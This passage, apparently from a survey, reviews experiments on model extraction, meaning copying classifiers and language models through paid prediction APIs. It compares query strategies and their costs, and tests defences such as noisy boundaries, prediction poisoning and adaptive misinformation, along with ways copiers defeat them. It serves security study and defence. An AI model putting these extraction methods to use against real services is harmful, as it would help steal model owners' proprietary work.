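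Trained models can also be harder to copy with chosen queries than the theory suggests. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines a method by Carlini and colleagues for recovering all the weights of a ReLU network from class labels, supposedly with a polynomial number of queries. In networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard collections of small images, the paper found units that stayed on for almost every random input. Switching one of them off could take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth, and failing to do so causes errors in recovering later layers. The paper offers an algorithm that handles such units. A copier who only wants matching answers needs this algorithm less, because a unit that never switches off behaves like a linear function.

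## Experiments on linear classifiers and decision trees

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran random and chosen queries against the same models. They trained logistic regressions on six two-class data sets with between 2 and 112 features. A logistic regression calculates a probability for each class, but its boundary is flat, so a copier who sees only the class label faces a halfspace. They compared three ways of collecting labels to train a copy:

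- With uniform queries, the copier draws all the inputs at random.
- With line search, the copier runs binary searches to find inputs close to the boundary.
- With adaptive retraining, the copier trains a first copy on random inputs, queries points along that copy's own boundary, retrains, and repeats this for several rounds.

Both methods that searched for the boundary did clearly better than uniform queries, and adaptive retraining did best. It needed an average of 827 queries, costing 8 cents at Amazon's price, to produce a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the error of uniform queries but did not state how many would match that result. These models had 41 parameters on average, so the d/ε rule for passive learning suggests around 4,000 uniform queries, ignoring constant factors.

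Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), had already used line searches to reverse-engineer spam filters. Their attack searches for the boundary along one feature at a time. In the 2016 tests it took about 2,050 queries on average, and it was more accurate than adaptive retraining with the same number of queries. But it stops working if the server itself converts categories such as "married" into numbers, because the copier can then no longer change a feature's value smoothly. Adaptive retraining worked about as well with this conversion as without it.

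Choosing queries helped less with more complicated models. On linear models with several classes, adaptive retraining still worked best, but line search was no better than uniform queries, possibly because the copier had to divide the searches among several boundaries. About 26,000 queries, costing $2.60, gave over 99.9% agreement. On small neural networks, neither way of choosing queries helped much.

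The copier's choice of inputs did not matter when the server returned probabilities as well as labels. Each answer then gives one linear equation, as in linear regression. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recovered the two-class models almost exactly with 41 queries on average, and no query depended on an earlier answer. On models with several classes, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies trained on labels alone.

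### Searches that need close to the minimum number of queries

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested newer query-synthesis algorithms on servers that return only labels. Their largest halfspace had 64 features and was trained on Digits, a collection of small images of handwritten numerals. With truthful answers, the version-space search reached a geometric error of 0.001 with 700 queries and 0.0001 with 900. The 900 queries cost 9 cents. The counting argument for halfspaces gives a minimum of about 840 binary answers for an error of 0.0001, so a better algorithm could save very little.

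These runs stopped when the geometric error reached the target, but a real copier cannot measure that error without already having the original. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also tried stopping once ten successive copies had barely changed. On Digits, this rule ended the search after 493 queries with an error of 0.0077, which means the copy disagreed with the original on about 0.25% of evenly spread inputs. The rule failed for the noise-tolerant search of Chen and colleagues because its successive estimates differ too much. A copier using that search would have to set the number of queries beforehand or use some queries to test the copy.

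The Lowd-Meek attack did worse in these tests. Its error was 0.071 after 189 queries on the Wine data, 0.162 after 940 on Breast Cancer, and 0.665 after 1,879 on Digits. The Digits copy would disagree with the original on about 22% of evenly spread inputs. The number of queries the attack needs depends on the smallest weight in the model, because changing a feature with almost no weight hardly moves an input towards the boundary. Pixels that are blank in nearly every image would have almost no weight, which may explain the poor result on Digits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that Lowd and Meek did not design their attack to minimise geometric error.

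When the server flipped 40% of its answers, the noise-tolerant search needed 36,546 queries to reach an error of 0.0001 on Digits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as about a fortyfold increase, but they are comparing it with a different algorithm, which used 900 queries. With truthful answers, the noise-tolerant search would need about 1,500 queries, so the flipping itself multiplied the number of queries by roughly 24. The 36,546 queries cost $3.65 at Amazon's price and would have cost $18 at Microsoft's price of $0.0005 per prediction. Google charged by computing time instead of by query.

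### Tests of the 2014 defence

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their defence, which draws a new halfspace for every query, on 15 data sets from the University of California, Irvine's public archive. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the copiers in that test were the disagreement-based active learner of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner and one by Balcan, Broder and Zhang that requests labels for inputs close to its current boundary. The learners' geometric error was typically about ten times larger against this defence than against a server that kept a single halfspace.

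This ratio does not show how good the copies were. For example, after an increase from 0.001 to 0.01, a copy would still agree with the original on 99.7% of evenly spread inputs. Both learners also concentrate their queries where the defence adds the most noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not mention a passive learner in the 2014 test.

The newer searches also failed against this defence in their own experiments. Most of the inputs the searches generated were very close to the boundary, and the noise-tolerant search's queries had average flip probabilities of about one half.

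The averages slightly above one half are inconsistent with the probit model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain them, because such errors should largely cancel over hundreds of queries. More likely, the halfspace used as the truth differed from μ, the mean of the server's draws. With σ = 0.125, a geometric distance of about 0.006 between them would give some queries a flip probability of 52%. Measuring the flips against μ would test this explanation. If the averages were still clearly above 50%, the draws could not have the bell-shaped distribution that the proof assumes.

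### What averaging cost in practice

Averaging over random inputs recovered the halfspaces. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that a geometric error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, and an error of about 0.001 took around 10 million. At Amazon's price, these cost $1 and $1,000. The copier can send all the queries in parallel, because none depends on an earlier answer.

For 64 features, σ = 0.125, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula in their algorithm gives about 110 million queries, which would cost $11,000. Even with the constant cut by a factor of 1,000, the largest reduction they suggest, it gives about 110,000 queries, 11 times the reported maximum of 10,000.

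The earlier estimates of typical error, 10,000 to 20,000 samples for an error of 0.1 with 64 features, are much closer to the experimental results. But for an error of 0.001 they rise to at least 100 million samples, so someone copying the Digits model to that precision should expect to pay $10,000 or more. The reported 10 million is about right for a halfspace with ten features or slightly fewer.

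The paper reports no runs of the averaging learner against a truthful server or one that flips answers at a constant rate. Its experiments show that averaging works where two particular searches fail. How much a learner loses against those other servers by giving up the choice of queries has to be worked out from theory.

Y. Chen (not the Chen of the noise-tolerant search) later developed other randomised support vector machines and cites the 2014 defence. In experiments, these classifiers resisted various attacks and remained accurate. This is little evidence that they resist copying unless the attacks include averaging the answers or fitting the noise model.

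### Kernel machines

A kernel support vector machine transforms the features and then separates the classes with a flat boundary, which can be curved in terms of the original features. If the transformed space has finitely many dimensions, a copier may be able to search it as if the model were linear, but the common radial-basis kernel gives it infinitely many. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that every query in the transformed space must correspond to a real input, or the server cannot answer it.

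*Deconstructing Kernel Machines* describes bracketing, a method for studying such models from labels alone by closing in on points on the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues used retraining instead. Adaptive retraining again did better than uniform queries, reaching over 99% agreement with about 2,050 queries on average.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by moving the search to the copier's own computer. In each round, the copier generates random inputs, scores them with the current copy, and sends the server only the one closest to the copy's boundary. The copier then retrains the copy with the new label. The table compares this extended method with their rerun of adaptive retraining.

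| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Test accuracy | Extended method: queries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast Cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The extended method used between 5 and about 230 times fewer queries, but its copies were three to four percentage points less accurate on three of the four data sets. Part of the reduction in queries may come from stopping earlier. The exception was Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, where the extended method produced a more accurate copy from only 48 labels. That is too few to determine a boundary over the roughly 100 features that Tramèr and colleagues used for Adult, so most of the test inputs must have been easy to classify.

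Both methods in the table are active. The comparison shows how much the choice of active algorithm matters, but it has no column for random queries.

### Decision trees

The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues copies a decision tree by using each reply to identify the leaf that the input reached. This works because services often return a confidence score with the class, and different leaves usually have different scores. The copier changes one feature at a time and notes when the reply changes, which reveals the conditions for reaching each leaf.

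The attack was tested on eight public decision trees from BigML, a prediction service. It copied a tree exactly if every leaf gave a different reply. The largest tree, with 318 leaves, took 101,057 queries, or 29,609 if the attacker could leave features blank. For most of the trees that predicted classes, rounding the confidence scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack.

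Tramèr and colleagues did not test copying trees from labels alone. They expected retraining to work badly, because standard programs build a tree one split at a time and may miss the best overall tree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested it with an algorithm called importance-weighted active learning (IWAL). The copier generates uniformly random inputs and treats each one as follows:

1. The copier finds the tree that best fits the labels so far, and the best alternative that would give this input a different answer.
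2. If the two trees fit about equally well, the copier requests the label. If the first fits much better, the copier requests it only with some lower probability p.
3. The copier gives each label a weight of 1/p. A label requested with probability 0.1 therefore counts ten times, which makes up for similar inputs that the copier skipped.

| Data set | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | IWAL queries | Path-finding queries |
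|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.2% | 80.2% | 244,188 | 18,323 |
| Steak | 52.1% | 73.1% | 1,334 | 5,205 |
| Iris | 86.8% | 89.4% | 361 | 246 |
| GSS happiness | 79.0% | 79.3% | 254,892 | 18,907 |

On Adult, the copy was almost as accurate as the original, although the copier had labels only for randomly generated inputs. IWAL took 13 times as many queries as path finding and cost $24 instead of $2. It is not fully passive, because earlier answers influence which labels the copier requests. A copier who requested a label for every random input would probably need more queries, but the paper does not report how many inputs IWAL skipped.

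IWAL produced trees that were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't determine how often the copies gave the same answers as the originals. With accuracies of 81.2% and 80.2%, the two Adult trees could agree on anything from 61% to 99% of test inputs. On Steak, a survey about how Americans like their steak, the copy was 21 percentage points more accurate than the original, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of inputs. Such a large improvement is suspicious, because the copy learned only from the original's answers.

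### More features and real query logs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested halfspaces with at most 64 features. The 2014 defence could be much stronger with more features if the operator can keep the same amount of noise. With 10,000 features and σ = 0.125, averaging would need about 250 million samples to reach an error of 0.1, according to the earlier formulas. These would cost $25,000, compared with $2 for 64 features. Choosing the queries would barely help, because any strategy would need almost as many samples.

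An operator could use that much noise only if customers' inputs were unusually far from the boundary. If inputs are scaled to length 1, a random input would typically be 0.01 from the boundary, but a customer's would have to be at least 0.25 away for the server to answer it correctly about 98% of the time. Customers' inputs could be that far away if real data vary in only a few directions. But a copier with similar data could then submit those data instead of random directions and learn only the part of the boundary that matters to customers. Experiments on small halfspaces with evenly spread inputs cannot show whether such data would help the operator or the copier more.

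Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran the server themselves, so nobody was watching for suspicious queries. They did check whether an operator could have detected the two searches, using a statistical test that compares the average of a batch of queries with the average of the training data. On Breast Cancer, Adult and Mushroom, batches of between 93 and 600 queries were enough to distinguish the queries from the training data with near certainty. They did not report this test for the averaging learner, but its random directions average out to zero, so the test would detect them too if the real data had a clearly different average. They caution against discarding all unusual inputs, because honest customers may also need predictions for outliers.

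## Experiments on neural networks that answer truthfully

When a halfspace answers truthfully, a copier who chooses queries can do without most of the labels that random sampling would need. In experiments on neural networks, the savings have been much smaller. With the same number of queries, copiers who picked images or texts from a large pool usually did only a few percentage points better than those who drew from it at random. Changing the pool often made more difference than choosing queries from it.

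### Learning which photographs to send

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) copied four image classifiers that returned a probability for every class. The random copier sent 60,000 photographs drawn at random from a pool and trained a copy on the answers. The adaptive copier sent the same number, but each answer raised or lowered the score of the photograph's category, and the copier drew more often from categories with high scores.

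The experiments used three pools of images. The first was ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The second was a selection of 550,000 Flickr photographs from OpenImages. The third combined both with the training images of all four originals, for a total of 2.2 million images. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the original's task.

| Task | Original | Mixed pool, random | Mixed pool, adaptive | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | OpenImages, random | OpenImages, adaptive |
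|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 76.6% | 82.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 68.3% | 76.3% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 58.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 47.0% | 47.7% |

Choosing queries helped most with the mixed pool, adding six to eight percentage points on three of the four tasks. A random draw of 60,000 images from that pool would include about 160 of the bird classifier's 6,000 training photographs. The adaptive copier could concentrate on the bird categories, and it matched the random copier's 68.3% after only 10,000 queries. With ImageNet and OpenImages, the average gain was about one point.

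Orekondy and colleagues say that the adaptive strategy consistently improved accuracy, but on the eye disease classifier it did worse than random choice with two of the three pools. They explain that this classifier was confident about every image, so its replies did little to guide the copier.

The adaptive copier also used the photographs' category labels, which the random copier ignored, so some of the gain may have come from the labels rather than the replies. A copier who knew that the original model classified birds could have used the labels to send mostly bird photographs without looking at any replies.

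For the mixed pool, the best scoring rule favoured categories for which the original model gave confident answers. Photographs that it classified with low confidence mostly had nothing to do with its task. This rule is the reverse of the usual one in active learning. In Settles's examples, the learner queries inputs for which its own predictions are uncertain.

### Choosing by what the copy already knows

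*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) makes a cleaner comparison because it removed the category labels. The original models returned only the most likely class. The copier chose its queries from a pool of 120,000 downsized ImageNet photographs for three image classifiers and 89,000 Wikipedia passages for three text classifiers. It began with a small random batch, trained a first copy, used that copy to pick the next batch, and repeated this for ten rounds.

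The experiments used several ways of choosing queries. Uncertainty sampling takes the inputs for which the copy's prediction is least certain. K-centre spreads the queries out by taking the inputs whose predicted class probabilities are furthest from those of the inputs already labelled. DFAL takes inputs close to the copy's decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input would flip the copy's answer.

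The table gives the agreement between copy and original for random choice and for K-centre. The last column is for copies trained on 100,000 noise inputs (random pixels or random words).

| Original's task | Random, 10,000 | K-centre, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | K-centre, 30,000 | Noise, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 91.6% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 20.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8% | 64.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 10.6% |
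| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 67.7% | 70.9% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.5% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 75.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.7% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 53.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 74.5% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 35.5% |

K-centre beat random choice in 28 of 30 comparisons across five budgets between 10,000 and 30,000 queries, by an average of two percentage points. On traffic signs and news, 20,000 K-centre queries gave about the same agreement as 30,000 random ones, which saves a dollar at Amazon's price. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice in seven of the 30 comparisons.

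Individual results are noisy. On IMDB, the random copier's agreement fell by four points when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, so a gap of one or two points in a single row is weak evidence. The average over 30 comparisons is better evidence that the gain is real but small.

The form of the server's answers mattered much more. With 10,000 chosen queries, returning full probabilities instead of class labels raised agreement from 64% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 87% on traffic signs.

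Queries near the boundary should be most useful for fooling the original with slightly altered images, because such attacks depend on exactly where the boundary runs. Pal and colleagues used each copy to make altered images and tried them on the original. On MNIST, the images fooled the original 60% of the time when DFAL had chosen the copy's queries and 50% when the queries were random. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on random queries did slightly better than every copy trained on chosen ones, and on traffic signs the difference was less than half a percentage point.

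*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, correctly credits this attack with higher agreement from fewer queries, but researchers still treat random querying as a serious attack. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) tests its defence against the non-adaptive version of the Knockoff attack, on the grounds that this version performs as well as any known attack and its queries resemble ordinary traffic. *CREDIT* (2026), which develops a way for owners to prove that a model is a copy of theirs, also includes random querying and describes a copier who uses it as weaker but still realistic.

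### Which pool, and which inputs from it

In a more recent study, *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) separate the effect of the pool from the effect of choosing queries within it. They copied CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels, with budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries. One pool held the original's own training images. Another came from CINIC-10, a different collection with the same ten classes. The third held pictures of those classes generated by Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The table shows agreement with one of the originals after 10,000 queries, for random choice and for the best of three methods of optimising the queries.

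| Pool | Random choice | Best optimised queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's training images | 91.0% | 91.9% | 0.9 points |
| CINIC-10 | 84.7% | 86.0% | 1.3 points |
| Generated images | 73.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 points |

When queries were chosen at random, using the original model's training images instead of generated ones improved the copy by almost 18 points. Optimising the queries added at most five points. Even 1,000 random training images gave a better copy (82.5%) than all 45,000 generated ones (77.3%).

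On the generated pool, active learning gained an average of two points across three originals and four budgets, the same as K-centre in the earlier study. The results ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 5.2. The losses occurred at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, perhaps because the first copy was too inaccurate to help pick useful images. At 45,000 queries the copier has used the entire pool, so there is nothing left to choose.

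These gains are probably small partly because a network's boundary, unlike a halfspace's, can bend differently in every region, so a query in one region reveals little about the boundary in another. This fits Castro and Nowak's rates for curved boundaries, which are almost the same for chosen queries and random samples when there are many features.

A poor pool also gives the copier a wrong estimate of the copy's quality, because random samples measure agreement reliably only on inputs of their own kind. The copy agreed with the original on 92% of the generated images that the copier had set aside for testing, but on only 73% of real test images. With CINIC-10, the copier would have underestimated agreement, measuring 74% instead of 85%.

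Sending more queries can partly make up for a worse pool. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, an earlier attack called Copycat CNN produced a copy with 94% accuracy from 3.4 million photographs unrelated to the original's task, and one with 90% accuracy from 269,000 related photographs. The higher accuracy doesn't show that unrelated photographs work better, because the attack used about 13 times as many of them.

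A copier can also get more from a pool of images without choosing which ones to label. Jagielski and colleagues used semi-supervised learning, in which the copy also learns from unlabelled images, for instance by being trained to give the same answer to slightly altered versions of an image. Their pool was the original model's training images, and the server returned probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues list 91.4% agreement for this method after 1,000 queries and 94.0% after 4,000. Their own label-only copies reached 82.5% with 1,000 random queries and no unlabelled images, though part of the difference between the two methods at 1,000 queries must come from the probabilities.

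### Why copies match right answers better than mistakes

A copy can reach high accuracy much more easily than it can agree with the original on every input. One of the original networks in the 2025 experiments classified 93.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. Its copy, trained on 45,000 of the original's training images, classified 96.7% correctly. The copy probably did better than the original because it started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

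The two models still disagreed on 650 images. The copy was right and the original wrong on 452 of them, the original was right and the copy wrong on 146, and they gave different wrong answers on the other 52. The copy matched 98% of the original's right answers but only 21% of its mistakes. The copies of the other two originals matched 44% and 51% of the originals' mistakes.

Right answers are easier to match than wrong ones because they follow from what the image shows. Two networks that have both learned to recognise cats will agree on most cats, even if their internals differ. Mistakes can depend on random details of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the images, so a copy trained with different ones tends to make different mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues had already concluded that this randomness prevents a copier from guaranteeing high agreement.

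The copier may also see few mistakes to learn from, because networks usually make few errors on their own training images. The results of Oliynyk and colleagues fit this explanation. With 45,000 queries and the same type of copy, training on CINIC-10 reproduced 43% of this original's mistakes, while training on the original's own images reproduced 30%. The CINIC-10 copy still agreed with the original less often overall (89.6% compared with 93.4%). The other two originals showed the same pattern.

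Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an original model's accuracy limits how closely a copy can agree with it. This is only a tendency, since their own comparison includes an attack by Pape and colleagues that reached 94.1% agreement with an original that was 93.7% accurate.

Exact agreement would also require labels for inputs that random samples rarely include. If a copy differs from the original on one image in 10,000, a random draw of 45,000 images contains, on average, only four or five that could reveal the difference.

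### How much the original's labels contribute

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that these attacks succeed mostly because of the copier's own data and knowledge. In its experiments, having data like the original's training data affected the copy much more than how the copier picked queries. Copies trained on the original's labels did no better than copies trained on true labels. On this view, the server saves the copier the cost of hiring people to label images, but its answers reveal little about where its particular boundary runs.

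The 2025 results support the point about prior knowledge. With 1,000 of the original's training images, a copy that started from an ImageNet-trained network reached 82.5% agreement, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 51%. This gap is far larger than any gain from choosing queries, although the two copies also differed in design. With 45,000 images, the gap shrank to two points. Zhao and colleagues likewise name pretrained models and active selection of queries as the two main reasons why attacks with related data succeed.

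The bird classifier in the Knockoff experiments is harder to explain this way. ImageNet's categories cover only about 1% of the classifier's 200 species, yet a copy trained on its answers to random ImageNet photographs reached 68% accuracy. A photograph of a truck has no true label among 200 birds, so the copier could not have replaced the server with human labellers. The copy must have learned much of the difference between species from the probabilities the original assigned to unrelated photographs. Earlier training on ImageNet had taught it to pick out shapes and textures, but not which species those belonged to. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* is therefore most convincing about copiers who already have suitable images and need only labels.

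### Copying without any data

Some attacks use no natural inputs, but pure noise is not enough. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, a copy trained on 100,000 noise images agreed with the original model on 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The original assigned most of the noise to a few classes and rarely returned the others, so the copy could not learn to recognise them.

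Most data-free attacks therefore train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. The copier adjusts the generator to produce images on which the copy and the original disagree, trains the copy on the original's answers, and repeats. To find out how to adjust the generator, the copier often has to send several slightly altered versions of the same image, which uses many queries. In this form of query synthesis, feedback from earlier answers partly replaces the missing data.

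Among the CIFAR-10 attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues compare, the best data-free one reached 94.0% accuracy with 20 million queries to a server that returned probabilities, or 400 queries for each of the original's 50,000 training images. When the server returned only labels, the same attack reached 87.9% after 8 million queries. Twenty million queries would cost $2,000 at Amazon's price, or $20,000 to $40,000 at the $1 to $2 per thousand that Orekondy and colleagues give for image-recognition services.

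Oliynyk and colleagues needed only 10,000 actively chosen queries, using the images from Stable Diffusion, to make a copy with 78.5% accuracy. They call this attack data-free too, because the copier collects no photographs. But Stable Diffusion had learned from a vast number of images, the copy began with ImageNet training, and the copier had to know the original's ten classes to request suitable pictures. The result shows that a public image generator can easily supply a pool of queries, but it isn't a like-for-like improvement on attacks that start from random numbers.

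### Text classifiers and language models

In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) sent random sequences of words to text models built on BERT, an early pretrained language model. With some simple rules for each task, these nonsense queries were enough to make effective copies, including for question answering. The copies also started from a pretrained model, so they did not have to learn English from the queries.

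Pal and colleagues' text copies had no such start, and those trained on random words usually matched the original poorly. After 100,000 nonsense queries, the copy agreed with the original 53% of the time on IMDB, where the original chooses between two answers, and 36% on news topics. Agreement was 76% on the shorter MR reviews, but 10,000 random Wikipedia passages worked as well there. Both studies compare queries drawn from different pools of text, and neither the nonsense nor the Wikipedia passages in these comparisons depended on earlier replies.

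A fair test of chosen prompts for language models would keep the pool, the number of prompts and the training procedure the same, and vary only how the copier picks prompts. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) partly meets these conditions by giving six attacks the same query budget. It scores each copy separately for capability, similarity to the original's behaviour and output quality. Some attacks take their prompts from a fixed shared pool, while two, Model Leeching and QEDKS, construct their own. However, each attack also keeps its own training procedure, so a better copy could be due to either the prompts or the training.

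Results from ordinary distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, apply only partly to model extraction. A developer who owns both models can save training time by generating a million answers and keeping the best 50,000, but a copier who did the same would have to pay for all million. Selection reduces a copier's bill only if it happens before the server answers. Developers also tend to judge the new model by how well it performs. A selection method that improves its performance may not improve its agreement with the original, and could reduce it by filtering out the original's mistakes.

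## Experiments on neural networks and language models with altered answers

When image classifiers answered truthfully, choosing queries from a pool usually raised agreement by only a few percentage points. A server that alters its answers can affect agreement much more. How much this harms the copy depends on the kind of inputs the copier sends and which part of each answer it uses. These factors often matter more than whether earlier answers influenced the queries.

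### Near coin tosses around the boundary

In 2019, Zheng and colleagues proposed the boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) for two-class models. Like the 2014 halfspace defence, it adds noise near the decision boundary. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as an extra layer that identifies inputs close to the boundary and adds noise to their answers. Finding these inputs is harder for a neural network than for a halfspace, because no formula gives the position of the network's boundary. The privacy guarantee limits how much the answers to two inputs near the boundary reveal about whether their true labels are the same.

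Zheng and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks on the Mushroom and Adult data. According to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), they set the zone's width parameter to 0.125, and the server flipped 48% of its answers inside the zone. Honest customers lose accuracy only inside the zone, so if 5% of their inputs fall there, the server flips 2.4% of their answers.

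BDPL relies on the copier needing reliable answers near the boundary. The halfspace theory suggests two ways this can fail. One is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. This works, although it is expensive, because BDPL's flip probability never exceeds 48%, unlike that of the probit noise in the 2014 defence, so Proposition 1 applies. With the tighter inequality of Chen and colleagues, the 900-query search would need about 14,000 repeats per query, or 13 million queries costing $1,300. Storing each answer and returning it whenever the query is repeated would stop this. The 2023 survey reports that later researchers devised an attack that BDPL cannot withstand without such a cache.

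Storing answers would not stop a copier who averages over random inputs. For a halfspace with 64 features and a zone reaching 0.125 on either side of the boundary, about two thirds of random directions fall in the zone. Those inputs add little to the average anyway, so the zone only raises the number of samples needed for a geometric error of 0.1 from 10,000 to about 26,000.

This calculation does not carry over directly to neural networks, but the published tests also suggest that more queries weaken the defence. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) calls BDPL's effect very significant, but notes that the extraction rate in Zheng and colleagues' experiments approached 90% when the copier sent many queries. Tramèr and colleagues had reached over 99% agreement with two-class models that answered truthfully, so the noise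 probably still reduced the copier's success somewhat.

### Probabilities that mislead training

Many image classifiers return a probability for every class, which gives the server more to alter than a single label. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, designed alterations to disrupt the copier's training. A copier usually trains by gradient descent, in which each answer shifts the copy's weights in some direction. The server tries to make that direction as wrong as possible:

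1. The server keeps a network with random weights as a stand-in for the copy, which it cannot see.
2. For each class, it calculates how the stand-in's weights would shift if the answer gave that class a probability of 100%. It picks the class whose shift differs most in direction from the one the true answer would cause.
3. It mixes the true probabilities with this misleading answer, up to a fixed limit on the total change.

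Orekondy and colleagues tested the defence on six image classifiers, with 50,000 queries per attack. Some copiers started from a few real images and repeatedly altered them based on the current copy, a form of query synthesis. The Knockoff copier sent natural images from a separate collection. The table gives accuracies without the defence, and for the altered images it shows the best of three methods.

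| Task | Original | Altered images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.0% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 92.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 72.2% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| 200 bird species | 80.4% | 21.5% | 65.1% |
| 256 kinds of object | 80.0% | 29.5% | 74.6% |

Natural images did better than invented queries on every task, by up to 45 percentage points, so being able to invent queries did not make up for a lack of varied data. With the defence, the copies' accuracy fell by 30 to 53% on the digits and 13 to 28% on the birds, while the server's own accuracy fell by 1 to 2%. Orekondy and colleagues also report that copiers needed ten to a hundred times more queries to get the same result.

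The defence works only against a copier who trains on the returned probabilities. If the most likely class stays the same, a copier can train on that label alone. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests without their defence, training only on labels lowered the Knockoff copier's accuracy by just 0.2% on CIFAR-10 but by up to 23.4% on the bird dataset. A defence that preserves the top label therefore has no effect on a copier who already uses only labels, but it can still hurt one who would otherwise have learned from the probabilities.

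Larger alterations can change the top label too, but then honest customers get wrong answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, increased the poisoning until the server's accuracy fell to zero. Even then, copies of the digit classifier and of a classifier for 17 kinds of flower were right nearly half the time. The altered probabilities remained correlated with the true ones, so the copier could learn from them although the top class was always wrong. Similarly, in the theory of constant flipping with several classes, a copier can recover the model even if most of the server's answers are wrong.

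Later designs try to make the alterations stronger or harder to undo. *How to Steer Your Adversary* redirects the copy's training and disturbs the gradients more than prediction poisoning did. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) consider a copier who knows about the defence and tries to reconstruct the original probabilities before training. This copier is like a halfspace copier who divides by 1 − 2ρ or fits the noise as part of the model. ModelGuard chooses its alterations by solving an optimisation problem, and uses information theory to make them resistant to such reconstruction. Tang and colleagues report much better protection against adaptive copiers than earlier defences, with less loss of usefulness.

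Any of these defences would have to change some labels to affect a copier who uses only labels, and honest customers who send the same inputs would get those wrong labels too.

### Wrong answers to unusual inputs

An operator can avoid this conflict if copiers and customers send different inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that existing attacks mostly used inputs unlike the original model's training data. Their defence, adaptive misinformation, answers such inputs with a second model trained to give wrong predictions.

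To recognise unusual inputs, the server looks at the highest probability its own model assigns to any class, since a trained classifier tends to be more confident about familiar inputs. The operator strengthens this tendency by also training the model on a collection of outliers, for which it should give every class the same probability. If p is the highest probability and τ a chosen threshold, the misleading model's share of the final answer is

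1 / (1 + e^(1000(p − τ)))

This is practically a switch. When p is one percentage point above the threshold, the customer gets almost exactly the true answer, and when it is one point below, almost exactly the misleading one. Raising τ catches more of the copier's queries but also misleads more honest customers. (The paper's text says that lowering τ has this effect, which contradicts its own formula.)

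Kariyappa and Qureshi tested a defence against two attacks on four image classifiers. The Knockoff attack sent 50,000 images from other collections, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The other attack started with 150 genuine images and altered them over six rounds. The defence reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

The paper's most striking comparison used a setting that reduced accuracy more for honest users. On the flower classifier, the Knockoff copy reached only 14.3% accuracy under adaptive misinformation, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. At this setting, both defences lowered the original classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, a loss of about seven percentage points for an honest user. The advantage of adaptive misinformation was much smaller against the copier who altered genuine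 images. When that copier trained on labels alone, adaptive misinformation was about as good as prediction poisoning or slightly better.

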